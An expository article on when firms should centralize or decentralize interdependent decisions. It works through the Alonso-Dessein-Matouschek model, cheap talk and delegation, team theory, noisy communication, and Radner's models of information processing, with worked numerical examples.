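# Centralized and decentralized decisions when several informed agents must coordinate

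## The problem: local information and decisions that must fit together

Organizations often have to make several decisions that depend on one another, when a different person knows the facts relevant to each. They can handle this in two broad ways. The people who know the facts can report to one decision-maker, who makes all the decisions, or they can talk to one another and each make the decision they know most about. Economists have mostly studied this choice in firms with several divisions, but armies and governments face it too. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), an article in the Kellogg School of Management's *Kellogg Insight*, starts with the American dispute, after the attacks of September 2001, over whether the intelligence agencies needed one overall director.

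A company might sell the same kind of product in the United States and Japan. Each country's manager knows what customers there like but has only a vague idea of tastes in the other country. A design made purely for Japanese tastes would bring in the most revenue in Japan. But producing two different designs costs more than producing one, because the company loses economies of scale, and both divisions bear that cost. Choosing the Japanese design well therefore requires some idea of what the American one will be.

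*Adaptation* means fitting a decision to the conditions of its own division, and *coordination* means keeping the two divisions' decisions close to each other. A *decision right* is the authority to choose a given design. Under *centralization*, a headquarters with no direct knowledge of either market holds both decision rights and listens to both managers before choosing. Under *decentralization*, each manager holds the decision right for his own market, and the two exchange messages before they choose. Managers also tend to care more about their own division's profit than the other's. This *own-division bias* gives them a reason to distort what they say.

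### A model with two divisions

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, turned this case into a model small enough to solve largely by hand. Write d1 and d2 for the two designs, as numbers on a line, and θ1 and θ2 for the *local conditions*: the designs that would suit each market best if coordination did not matter. Measured from the highest level each division could reach, the profits are

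π1 = −(d1 − θ1)² − δ(d1 − d2)²

π2 = −(d2 − θ2)² − δ(d1 − d2)²

The first squared term is the adaptation loss, which a division incurs when its design does not match local tastes. The second is the coordination loss, which both divisions incur equally when their designs differ. Because each loss is the square of a distance, doubling the distance quadruples the loss. The parameter δ is the *need for coordination*, the weight of the coordination loss relative to the adaptation loss. At δ = 0, neither division's loss depends on the other's design.

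Manager 1 observes θ1 alone, manager 2 observes θ2 alone, and headquarters observes neither. Everyone knows that the two conditions are independent, each with mean zero and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). Alonso and colleagues use uniform distributions and let the two variances differ. When several advisers have seen the same facts, a listener can sometimes check one against another. Headquarters cannot do this because the conditions are independent, so the American manager's report contains no information about Japan.

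Manager 1 maximizes λπ1 + (1 − λ)π2, and manager 2 maximizes (1 − λ)π1 + λπ2. The own-division bias λ ranges from 1/2, for a manager who cares equally about both divisions, to 1, for one who cares only about his own. Headquarters maximizes π1 + π2. Alonso and colleagues take λ as given and attribute it to pay, careers and performance reviews, which tend to depend on how well a manager's own division does. A firm that could set λ freely would choose 1/2, and the two structures would then perform equally well. Firms generally keep λ above 1/2 because a manager with little stake in his own division has little reason to work hard for it.

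The firm first assigns the decision rights. The managers then learn their local conditions and simultaneously send one round of messages, after which whoever holds the decision rights decides. The firm can commit only to the assignment of rights. Headquarters cannot promise in advance to respond to reports in a particular way or to pay for them. If it could, the revelation principle, a theorem about what commitment can achieve, would make centralization at least as good as decentralization in every case.

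### The best that full information allows

Suppose someone knew both θ1 and θ2 and cared about joint profit. Moving d1 a little towards d2 costs division 1 some adaptation and saves coordination losses in both divisions. At the best pair of designs these effects balance:

d1 − θ1 = −2δ(d1 − d2)

d2 − θ2 = 2δ(d1 − d2)

Adding the two equations gives d1 + d2 = θ1 + θ2, so the designs give way to each other by equal amounts. Subtracting the second from the first gives d1 − d2 = (θ1 − θ2)/(1 + 4δ), so the gap between the designs is a fraction of the gap between the tastes. Together they yield

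d1 = [(1 + 2δ)θ1 + 2δθ2] / (1 + 4δ)

d2 = [2δθ1 + (1 + 2δ)θ2] / (1 + 4δ)

Each design is a weighted average of the two markets' tastes, with more weight on its own market. If δ = 1 and the tastes are 5 and 0, the best designs are 3 and 2.

Substituting these designs into the profit functions gives a joint loss of 2δ/(1 + 4δ) times the squared taste gap, (θ1 − θ2)². The average squared gap equals the sum of the two variances, so the expected loss is 2δ/(1 + 4δ) per unit of total variance, or 0.4 at δ = 1. Even a perfectly informed and impartial decision-maker incurs this loss, because tastes differ between the two markets. As δ grows without limit, the loss rises towards 1/2 and the best policy approaches a single design at the average of the two tastes.

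Cruder rules do worse. The same profit functions give these expected losses at δ = 1, per unit of total variance:

| Rule for choosing the designs | Adaptation loss | Coordination loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each design fits its own market exactly | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One fixed design for both, whatever the tastes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One design for both, at the average of the tastes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
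| Full-information optimum | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

At this value of δ, knowing the tastes reduces the loss more than letting the designs differ. Matching a single design to the average taste cuts the loss from 1 to 0.5, and allowing two slightly different designs cuts it by only another 0.1. But nobody in the company knows both tastes, so someone has to share what they know.

### Advice and delegation with one informed agent

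Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they cost nothing to send, bind nobody, and cannot be verified by the listener. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models of verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but cannot lie. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what an informed sender will tell a receiver who then acts. Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants to act on exactly that number, and the sender wants an action 0.05 higher. Only coarse reports can be sustained, because if the receiver believed exact ones, the sender would add 0.05, and a receiver who expected this would subtract it. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender says only whether the number is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47, and at each boundary he is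 indifferent between the two neighboring messages. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium reveals only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found and repaired errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem still holds.

The receiver might do better to hand the decision over. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal, the person who holds the authority to begin with, should delegate to the better informed agent rather than merely ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the numerical example, the receiver's expected squared error with three intervals is about 0.016. If the sender decides, he overshoots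 by 0.05 every time, so the squared error is only 0.0025. Keeping control gives the smaller error only when the sender's bias exceeds about 0.29, and his messages already convey nothing once the bias reaches 0.25. The ranking depends on the setting. *Accept or Reject* treats a principal who can only accept or refuse a project, and there, if the principal has no information of his own, informative advice and delegation lead to the same outcome. In *Informational control and organizational design* the ranking reverses, because the principal can limit how precisely the expert learns the facts.

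### What a second informed agent changes

Dessein's argument works because delegation puts the decision where all the relevant knowledge is. With two informed managers there is no such place. Give the Japanese manager the right to choose the Japanese design, and he will fit it to Japanese tastes without any loss of information, but he still has to guess the American design. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, manager 1 chooses

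d1 = [λθ1 + δE(d2)] / (λ + δ)

where E(d2) is the design he expects from manager 2. The larger δ is, the more his choice rests on this expectation and the less on what he knows himself. So managers who hold all the authority still need to talk, and the trouble with cheap talk returns, because each would like the other to give way more than the other wants to.

When δ = 1 and managers care only about their own divisions (λ = 1), the expected loss per unit of total variance is 0.75 if they do not communicate. It would be 0.44 if each knew the other's local conditions, compared with an optimum of 0.4. Selfish choices by fully informed managers therefore add about 0.04 to the loss, and ignorance of the other market adds about 0.31. Selfishness also adds to the loss indirectly, because it makes the managers' messages less believable and so preserves some of that ignorance.

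Headquarters chooses both designs, so it never has to guess one while setting the other, and it gives both divisions' profits equal weight. But it knows only what the managers choose to tell it about local tastes, so vague reports leave both designs badly adapted. The two managers must therefore inform headquarters under centralization and each other under decentralization. In the one-agent problem, the agent had only headquarters to inform, and delegation made that unnecessary.

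### Hayek on local knowledge, Chandler on hierarchy

The case for leaving decisions to the people who know the facts is much older than these models. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central economic planning on the ground that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include the shipper who earns his living from half-empty tramp steamers and the estate agent who lives off temporary opportunities. He thought such knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. Conditions also change from day to day. He concluded that a central board could not solve the problem by first gathering all this knowledge and then issuing orders, and that the decision must be left to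 the "man on the spot".

Hayek thought this answered only part of the question, because the man on the spot also needs information that lets him fit his decisions to everyone else's. Hayek's answer was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Similarly, Manager 1's rule in the two-division model depends on the other manager's expected design but not on the reasons behind it. But Manager 1 cannot learn what that design will be from a market price, so he has to ask the other manager, who has an interest in the answer.

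Alfred Chandler, a historian of American business, drew a different lesson from the growth of large firms. Alonso and colleagues quote his claim in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that without a managerial hierarchy, a firm with many units "remains little more than a federation of autonomous offices". He argued that such federations often saved a little on information and transactions but could not raise productivity, because that took administrative coordination. Landes, in *Alfred Chandler*, a review essay on the book, describes the railroads of the 1840s and 1850s as the first firms of this kind, large enterprises spread over long distances that had to fit rolling stock, freight and timely passenger service into one system. The need for coordination in such a business is high, because a timetable that suits one stretch of line is of little use if it does not fit the timetable of the next.

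The hierarchy Chandler had in mind consisted of layers of professional managers who could oversee the parts of a firm and coordinate them. Landes contrasts it with the Ford Motor Company, where a single autocrat decided by whim and had no reliable reports to work from, because the firm estimated its income and spending by the height of its piles of paper. But some practitioners thought coordination did not require centralizing decisions. Alfred Sloan, the long-time head of General Motors, believed that committees could coordinate the divisions and leave their managers' authority intact.

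In the model's terms, Hayek was mainly concerned with the adaptation loss and Chandler with the coordination loss. This suggests decentralizing when δ is small and centralizing when it is large. Alonso and colleagues call this reasoning naive because δ also changes how much the managers are willing to reveal, and its effect depends on whether they are talking to headquarters or to each other.

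## Team theory: dispersed information and a common goal

If the managers of the two divisions cared equally about both divisions' profits (λ = 1/2), they would have no reason to mislead each other or headquarters, but the American manager still would not know Japanese tastes. The managers would then be what economists call a *team*, a group whose members share one objective but hold different information. Studying teams shows the losses that dispersed information causes when nobody has a motive to lie.

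The theory dates from the 1950s. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) presented the team as a deliberately simple first step towards a theory of organizations, which the logistics branch of the US Office of Naval Research had encouraged. Roy Radner published the central mathematical results in a 1962 article that began as Radner and Marschak's 1955 discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems*. Marschak and Radner's book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) examines how best to provide information and allocate it among people with common interests and beliefs. Early applications were modest. For example, *Some Team Models of a Sales Organization* treats the sales force of a wholesale bakery, chosen because it was simple and easy to quantify.

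### The parts of a team problem

*Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011), a survey of the field, sets out the framework. A team has a payoff that depends on the state of the world and on every member's action. Its *information structure* specifies what each member observes in each state, and each member's *decision rule* assigns an action to everything he might observe. To value a move from one information structure to another, the analyst finds the decision rules that give the highest expected payoff under each structure and takes the difference between the two payoffs.

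In the two-division model, the state is the pair of tastes (θ1, θ2), the actions are the designs d1 and d2, and the payoff is π1 + π2. Centralization and decentralization then differ only in who observes what when the designs are chosen.

Better information can never hurt a team, because a member who learns more can ignore it and act as before. He changes his decision rule only if the change helps everyone. This need not hold among people with different goals, because one person's better information may change how the others treat him.

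### Person-by-person optimality

Finding the best rules looks hard because each member's best rule depends on everyone else's. Marschak and Radner started from a weaker requirement. A set of rules is *person-by-person optimal* if no member could raise the team's expected payoff by changing only his own rule. The best set of rules must be person-by-person optimal, since otherwise changing one member's rule would improve it.

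But a poor set of rules may also pass this test. Suppose two offices must each pick a file format, and the team earns 2 if both pick the new one, 1 if both pick the old one, and nothing if they differ. When both use the old format, neither office can increase the team's earnings by switching alone, although the team would earn more if both switched.

Teams cannot get stuck in this way if the payoff is smooth and *concave* in the actions. Concavity means that a blend of two sets of actions earns at least the same blend of their payoffs. If a better set of rules existed, moving every member a small part of the way towards it would therefore raise the expected payoff. With a smooth payoff, the effect of many small moves is the sum of their separate effects, so at least one member could have raised the payoff by moving alone. The original rules were then not person-by-person optimal. The squared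 losses in the two-division model satisfy both conditions, so it is enough to check one manager at a time.

Radner also showed that the best rules are linear when the payoff is quadratic and all the uncertain quantities are jointly Gaussian. Ho and Chu (1972) give a short proof in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*. With Gaussian variables, a member's best estimate of anything he has not seen is a linear function of what he has seen, so if the others use linear rules, his best reply is linear too. The coefficients solve a system of linear equations that has exactly one solution. Because the payoff is concave, that solution is the best of all rules, linear or not. The theorem applies to *static* teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes.

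### What it costs not to talk

Take δ = 1, as before. The joint loss is

(d1 − θ1)² + (d2 − θ2)² + 2(d1 − d2)²

and the total variance is 2σ². A headquarters that receives no reports can do no better than one fixed design for both markets, with the loss of 1 per unit of total variance already calculated for that rule.

With λ = 1/2, manager 1's best reply becomes

d1 = θ1/3 + (2/3)E(d2)

and manager 2's has the same form. If they do not talk, each expects the other's design to be zero on average, which leaves d1 = θ1/3 and d2 = θ2/3. Each design misses its own market's taste by two-thirds of that taste, so the adaptation loss is (2/3)² = 4/9 per unit of total variance. The squared gap between the designs averages 1/9 of the total variance, and the coordination loss counts it twice, which adds 2/9. The total is 6/9, or 2/3.

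Managers who share a goal but do not communicate respond less to their own information than they would under full information. Each puts a weight of 1/3 on his own market's taste, instead of 3/5, because the other manager cannot see his decision and adjust toward it.

Since the loss under full information is 0.4, letting managers who don't communicate choose the designs, instead of an uninformed headquarters, is worth 1/3. Letting the managers share all their information is worth another 4/15, or about 0.267. A firm whose managers share its goal should pay for this exchange only if it costs less than 4/15.

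A meeting is not always worth its cost. Marschak and Radner analyzed *management by exception*, in which members act on their own in normal times and hold a meeting, at a fixed cost, when one of them observes something abnormal. In the two-division model, a meeting saves 4/15 of the sum of the squared tastes, averaged over whether the tastes lie on the same side of zero or on opposite sides. A taste twice as far from the average of zero contributes four times as much to that saving. The managers should therefore meet only when at least one market looks unusual.

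### Noisy channels

Communication is usually possible but imperfect. Let S be the *residual variance share*, the fraction of a local condition's variance that remains unknown to the receiver after the message. S ranges from 0 (perfect communication) to 1 (no communication). Suppose for now that the channels to headquarters and to the other manager are equally noisy.

Each taste is the sum of two parts, θ1 = m1 + e1 and θ2 = m2 + e2, where m1 is the receiver's best estimate of θ1 after the message and e1 is the remaining error. The estimate has variance (1 − S)σ² and the error has variance Sσ². The errors average zero whatever the messages were, so the estimates and the errors contribute separately to the expected loss.

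Headquarters knows only the estimates. It puts them into the full-information formula and chooses

d1 = (3m1 + 2m2)/5

d2 = (2m1 + 3m2)/5

The estimated parts of the tastes cause a loss of 0.4(1 − S). Neither design responds to the errors, which therefore add their whole variance, S, to the adaptation loss. Under centralization the loss per unit of total variance is

0.4(1 − S) + S = 0.4 + 0.6S

Now leave the designs to the managers, and suppose each sender knows what the receiver understood. Both of them can then work out m1 and m2, and they treat this shared part exactly as headquarters would. But manager 1 also knows e1. Manager 2 cannot react to it, so manager 1 follows the rule for managers who do not talk and adds a third of it to his design:

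d1 = (3m1 + 2m2)/5 + e1/3

The shared part again costs 0.4(1 − S), and the private part costs 2/3 for each unit of variance instead of 1. Under decentralization the loss is

0.4(1 − S) + (2/3)S = 0.4 + 0.267S

Noise in the channel therefore adds 2.25 times as much to the loss under centralization, since 0.6 divided by 4/15 is 2.25. To match the managers' loss, headquarters needs messages that are 2.25 times as precise, meaning that they leave 1/2.25 as much residual variance. For example, if the managers' messages to each other leave 45 percent of the variance unexplained, their loss is 0.52, and headquarters can match that only if the reports it receives leave no more than 20 percent unexplained.

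This result depends partly on the assumption that senders know what the receiver understood from their messages. Suppose instead that they never find this out, and that the tastes and the noise are Gaussian. Manager 1 then uses a rule of the form d1 = aθ1 + bm2, and has to guess how far manager 2 will move towards him. Solving the two best replies together gives a = 3/(5 + 4S) and a loss of (2 + 4S)/(5 + 4S).

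| Residual variance share S | Centralization | Decentralization, senders know what got through | Decentralization, senders do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Decentralization does better than centralization at every level of noise because managers who know everything headquarters would have known could always copy its decisions. They depart from those decisions only to use information that headquarters never learned. This holds for any δ, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on δ. When senders know what got through, headquarters needs messages (1 + 1/(2δ))² times as precise to do equally well. That factor is 9 at δ = 1/4 but only about 1.1 at δ = 10, because when coordination matters a great deal, even a manager who knows his own market perfectly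 makes little use of knowledge that the other manager lacks.

So in a team with equally good channels, a high need for coordination makes the choice between centralization and decentralization matter less, but does not by itself justify centralization. The case for headquarters has to rest on better or cheaper channels. For example, ten managers can inform headquarters with ten reports, but they need ninety if each writes separately to every other. Team theory can value almost any information structure but does not explain what the structure costs or whether it is feasible, which Garicano and Prat regard as the theory's main weakness. Models of limited attention and of delay in processing information are attempts to fill this gap.

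### Vertical and horizontal coordination

*Horizontal vs. Vertical Information Structure of the Firm* (Aoki, 1986) compares the two arrangements for a firm whose workshops depend on one another technologically and face uncertain costs. In the vertical structure, management coordinates the shops but has limited ability to monitor and respond to events on the shop floor. In the horizontal structure, the shops coordinate production among themselves without gathering the information in one place, and they get better at solving their own problems with experience.

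Aoki thus drops the assumption, which favored the managers in the calculation above, that each understands his own division perfectly from the start. Suppose instead that a share R of the variance of each local condition remains unknown even to the division's own manager. If the managers pool everything they do know, their loss is 0.4 + 0.6R, the same formula as for headquarters with R in place of S. Inexperienced shops may then do worse than a headquarters with skilled analysts at first, and better as they learn. Itoh (1988), in *Information Structures, Task Structures, and Coordination Systems*, also lets the firm choose its subordinates' skills, so that it decides both whether to employ specialists or generalists and whether to coordinate them hierarchically or horizontally.

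Team theory also bears on whom to hire. Garicano and Prat describe a 2002 result by Prat about a firm choosing between workers who are equally able but see the world differently. If the members' actions are complements, so that raising one makes it more worthwhile to raise the others, as with two designs that must fit together, the firm should hire people who see the world the same way, because mistakes do less harm when everyone makes the same one. If one member's action substitutes for another's, a mixed team is better. As an illustration, Garicano and Prat contrast armies, which typically send all their members to the same schools, with innovative businesses, which emphasize diversity.

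### Which units belong together

A firm with many units can put some of them under a common manager, who sees what happens in each, and leave the rest to coordinate at arm's length. Crémer (1980), in *A Partial Theory of the Optimal Organization of a Bureaucracy*, asked how to group units into divisions. In his model, units produce goods and ship them to one another, and each unit's costs are uncertain. A division observes only its own units' cost shocks, so it can adjust shipments among those units after the shocks occur, but shipments between divisions have to be fixed in advance.

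Crémer found that the best grouping minimizes the variance of shipments between divisions, regardless of their average size. Suppose an engine plant sends a large, steady supply of engines to a spare-parts warehouse and a smaller number to an assembly plant, in amounts that vary from week to week with costs at both plants. The engine plant belongs with the assembly plant, because a fixed plan can handle the shipments to the warehouse. Sometimes every possible grouping leaves volatile shipments between divisions, and then regrouping alone cannot solve the firm's problem.

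### Specialization and the use of local knowledge

Crémer took the jobs as given. Dessein and Santos (2006), in *Adaptive Organizations*, let the firm decide how many tasks to give each employee. Each task has a primary action, which should fit a local condition that only the employee in charge of the task observes, and complementary actions, which should match the primary actions of all the other tasks. An employee who holds several tasks coordinates them without loss. A message between employees gets through with probability p and is otherwise pure noise, and the sender never learns which. Giving people more tasks lowers productivity, as in Adam Smith's pin factory.

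Dessein and Santos illustrate the difficulty with an example from Kodak, which they take from the management writers Hammer and Champy. Several groups designed the parts of a camera at the same time from one basic design. Each group made changes, often improvements, without telling the others, and in the end the parts did not fit together.

The employee's best policy is easy to derive. Let there be n tasks, with t of them in each employee's hands, and give adaptation and coordination equal weight. If an employee moves his primary action a fraction k of the way from its planned value towards what local conditions call for, the adaptation loss is (1 − k)² per unit of variance. Employees elsewhere hold n − t actions that should match his, and each of them fails to follow with probability 1 − p, at a cost of k². Minimizing the sum gives

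k = 1/[1 + (n − t)(1 − p)]

With ten tasks, one per employee, and messages that get through half the time, k is about 0.18, so these highly specialized employees mostly stick to the plan and ignore what they know. If one employee did all ten tasks, k would be 1.

Better communication can make specialization more attractive by easing coordination between specialists, but Dessein and Santos found that it can also make specialization less attractive. In the ten-task example, when no message gets through, employees hardly depart from the plan, so there is little to coordinate, and giving each employee a second task lowers the expected loss by only 0.011 per task and unit of variance. When 90 percent of messages get through, employees use their local knowledge much more and depart further from the plan, and the second task lowers the loss by 0.029. When every message gets through, the second task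 does not lower the loss at all. Better communication may thus turn a rigid firm of specialists into a flexible one with broad jobs. Dessein and Santos point out that this fits the evidence of the 1990s, when information technology spread together with teamwork and less specialized work.

They also found that organizations tend towards extremes. Broad jobs are more valuable in a flexible firm and also make flexibility easier to achieve, so a firm that is only somewhat adaptive tends to do worse than either a very rigid or a very adaptive one. The assembly line is a rigid organization with extreme specialization and interdependence, and it works because managers closely script the workers' actions. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) adds that when attention is scarce, the firm should coordinate only a few tasks by communication and run the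 others to a plan.

### When actions carry messages

In all these models, what people observe does not depend on what their colleagues do. But if the American product comes out first and the Japanese manager can examine it, the American design also gives the Japanese manager information. The team is then no longer static, so Radner's theorem does not apply.

The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 how much this can change. His counterexample, described in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015), has two team members, quadratic costs and Gaussian uncertainty. The first sees a number exactly and may shift it at a cost. The second sees the shifted number with noise added and tries to match it.

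Suppose the original number has a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a shift adds 0.04 times its square to the team's loss. The best linear rules give an expected loss of 0.96. If the first member instead moves every positive number to +5 and every negative number to −5, the shifts add 0.40 on average. These two values are so far apart that the second member can almost always tell which one he is observing, so he makes practically no error. The expected loss is less than half that of the best linear rules because the shifts also give the second member information about the number.

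Because the first member's rule changes what the second member's observations mean, the expected cost is no longer convex in that rule, and a person-by-person optimum may be far from the best. Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists and that it is not linear. Almost half a century later, Gupta and colleagues noted that nobody had found the explicit form of the optimal pair. Linear rules are optimal, however, in a closely related problem they mention, the Gaussian test channel, which has a different quadratic cost.

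Ho and Chu found that the difficulty disappears if, whenever one member's action affects what another observes, the second also knows everything the first knew. The second member can then work out the first's action from their agreed rule, so seeing it tells him nothing new. The problem reduces to a static one, and linear rules are optimal again. For example, if the American manager passes on his market research along with the finished product, the Japanese manager does not have to infer American tastes from the design.

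### The difficulty of computing good rules

Even static teams can be hard to optimize when the payoff is not quadratic or the uncertainty is not Gaussian. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case would therefore also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

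Planning over time is harder still. In a decentralized, partially observable decision problem, several agents act over a number of steps, and each sees only its own partial signals about a changing situation. Bernstein and co-authors proved in 2002 that finding the best joint plan for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. Solving such a problem can take exponential time, and no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, a result that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

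A small case shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose two agents each act five times, choosing between two actions each time and receiving one of two possible signals between actions. An agent may face 31 different signal histories when it acts, so it has 2³¹ possible plans, about two billion. There are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans, and the value of each plan depends on the other agent's plan. If the agents could share every signal instantly and without cost, the problem would become one of planning for a single decision-maker, which is still hard but belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be easier. Decentralization makes better use of local knowledge once good rules exist, but working out those rules beforehand can be far harder than planning for a single decision-maker.

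### What the common goal leaves out

Team theory assumes that members report what they know and follow the rules that are best for everyone. In the noisy-channel calculation, S was a property of the channel, like static on a telephone line. Alonso and colleagues assume no such physical limits, and S instead depends on how far the interests of sender and receiver diverge, so it changes when the firm moves a decision right from one person to another. The factor of 2.25 measures how much better headquarters' information must be, but does not show whether biased managers would provide it.

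Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, asked how to make employees behave like a team. He considered a firm whose subunits are linked only through the decisions of its head, who relies on reports from their managers. A manager interested in his own subunit's profit may do better by sending false information, because his report influences a decision that affects him. The head could promise a wage only to those who act optimally, but he would have to know which actions were optimal, and he depends on the same managers for that information. Alternatively, he could give each manager a share of the whole firm's profit. In the two-division model, that would amount to setting λ = 1/2, and the head would need to know only the total profit. But a manager who decided badly would then bear only his share of the loss, and a colleague with the same share who had decided well would lose just as much.

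## Limited capacity to process information

Even when managers report honestly, headquarters still has to read their reports. This is trivial with two divisions, but a firm that sells hundreds of products in forty countries has to process a lot of information before its decisions can reflect what its managers know, and conditions change in the meantime. Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, gives the example of a firm that needs a year to process its recent sales figures. Its production plan will probably be obsolete long before it is finished. He estimates that more than a third of employees in US firms, and perhaps half, process information or support those who do.

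Radner and others modeled this work while keeping team theory's assumption that everyone shares the firm's goal.

### Radner's model: adding forty numbers

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as processors of limited capacity. They must add up N numbers, such as the expected sales of N shops, so that the firm can set its total output. Each processor keeps a running total and takes one unit of time to read each number, including the first, and add it. He can send his total to a colleague instantly, but the colleague takes one unit to read it, like any other number. Addition stands for any operation in which the grouping does not matter, such as finding the best of N projects.

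One processor needs 40 units of time to add 40 numbers. Eight processors can take five numbers each and finish those in 5 units, which leaves eight subtotals. In the sixth unit, four processors each add a colleague's subtotal to their own, leaving four. The seventh unit leaves two, and the eighth leaves the answer. Calling the processors A to H, the reporting lines are

```
A   reads 5 numbers, then the subtotals of B, C and E
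├── B   reads 5 numbers
├── C   reads 5 numbers, then the subtotal of D
│   └── D   reads 5 numbers
└── E   reads 5 numbers, then the subtotals of F and G
    ├── F   reads 5 numbers
    └── G   reads 5 numbers, then the subtotal of H
        └── H   reads 5 numbers
```

No arrangement of eight processors is faster. To see this, count the numbers that still have to be combined, whether unread or held as running totals. The first unit does not reduce the count, because the processors only load their first numbers. After that, each processor can remove at most one number per unit, so the count falls by at most P, the number of processors. It also cannot fall by more than half, because every addition uses up two numbers and leaves one. With 40 numbers and eight processors, the count after each unit is therefore at best 40, 32, 24, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. For any P up to N, the same reasoning gives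 the minimum delay

D = ⌊N/P⌋ + ⌈log₂(P + N mod P)⌉

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and N mod P is the remainder when N is divided by P. The first term is the time during which all the processors can be fully busy, and the second is the time it takes to merge what is left.

| Processors | Delay for 40 numbers | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 21 | 41 |
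| 4 | 12 | 43 |
| 8 | 8 | 47 |
| 12 | 7 | 51 |
| 40 | 7 | 79 |

Adding a second processor cuts the delay by 19 units. Going from eight processors to twelve cuts it by only one, and hiring more than twelve doesn't help, because even with unlimited staff the delay cannot be less than 1 + log₂N. Radner calls this the "iron law of delay", since a larger problem takes longer however many processors a firm employs. The delay grows slowly, and a large enough staff could process a million numbers in 21 units of time. But if a unit is the week a manager needs to read and understand a long report, 40 reports would take seven weeks, more than half of a quarter.

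The tree differs from an ordinary organization chart in two ways. B is as junior as H but reports directly to A, skipping the ranks of C and E, and A reads raw data like everyone else. Both differences keep people from waiting. In a conventional pyramid of the same eight people, with five clerks, two middle managers and one head, the clerks would each read eight numbers while the other three had nothing to do, and the total would take 12 units.

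AT&T called this practice "skip-level reporting", but Radner conceded that it did not seem widespread among firms, in a remark quoted in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (Cukrowski, 1995). Cukrowski argues that this is because people, unlike computers, make mistakes and disagree about what they are looking for. He finds that when a firm chooses among projects, skip-level trees remain efficient only in special cases, such as when all the evaluators have the same objective. Otherwise, the best structure depends on the decision and the people involved.

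### Specialization and a steady flow of work

Another reason for more regular hierarchies is that information usually keeps arriving. Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, study how a firm can process such a flow at the lowest cost. A firm then cares less about how soon it finishes one batch than about how often it can start a new one. Garicano and Prat compare three ways of handling batches of four items, using Radner's rule that each item or report takes one unit to read:

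| Who handles each batch | Delay | Total reading time | Time between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two people, one of whom also reads the other's subtotal | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Two people who read the data and a third who reads their subtotals | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The two-person team has the shortest delay and is a small version of Radner's tree. The three-person team looks like a conventional hierarchy and can accept a new batch every two units of time.

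But four people who each took every fourth batch could handle one batch per unit of time without talking to one another, and they would spend only four units of reading on each batch. Bolton and Dewatripont therefore need another reason for people to work together, which is that someone who always handles the same kind of information gets faster at it. Suppose two people divide the four items by type, so that each specializes in two. Reporting takes one extra unit of reading, so the arrangement saves labor if specialization cuts the time per item below three-quarters of a unit. It is efficient for several people to collaborate within a firm when specialization saves more time than communication takes.

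The efficient networks in Bolton and Dewatripont's model are centralized, and people delegate to subordinates only when overloaded. Information from different people also tends to take a similar number of steps to reach the top, whereas in the eight-person tree B's numbers take one step and H's take three. These results assume that the information must end up in one place.

Specialization can also make it harder for units to understand each other. Garicano and Prat illustrate this with a model, based on earlier work with Crémer, in which a salesman describes each client's problem to an engineer in a code of only two words. A word that covers more kinds of problem requires a longer diagnosis, so the code should reserve its narrower word for the more frequent problems. In one example, the density of problems rises steadily from zero across the range for one service and falls steadily to zero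 for the other. Each service has an expected diagnosis time of 0.47 with its own code and 0.50 with a common code. The common code is therefore worthwhile only if the services benefit enough from taking each other's clients when one of them is overloaded.

### Spreading the computation and spreading the authority

In Radner's tree, eight people share the work of computing a single total, and one person uses that total to set output. The decision is therefore centralized even though the processing is decentralized. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) uses the terms this way and counts decisions as decentralized only when people make several of them using different information. A headquarters that keeps all the decision rights is still centralized under this definition, even if it has a thousand analysts.

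A 1986 model by Sah and Stiglitz, summarized by Garicano and Prat, shows how much the allocation of authority can matter even when the processing of information stays the same. Two fallible people evaluate every project. Suppose each approves a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If either can launch a project alone, the firm accepts 96 percent of the good projects and 51 percent of the bad ones. If a project needs both approvals, the firm accepts 64 percent of the good ones and 9 percent of the bad ones. Garicano and Prat use this to explain why established firms with a reputation to protect put new products through many layers of approval and innovate less as a result.

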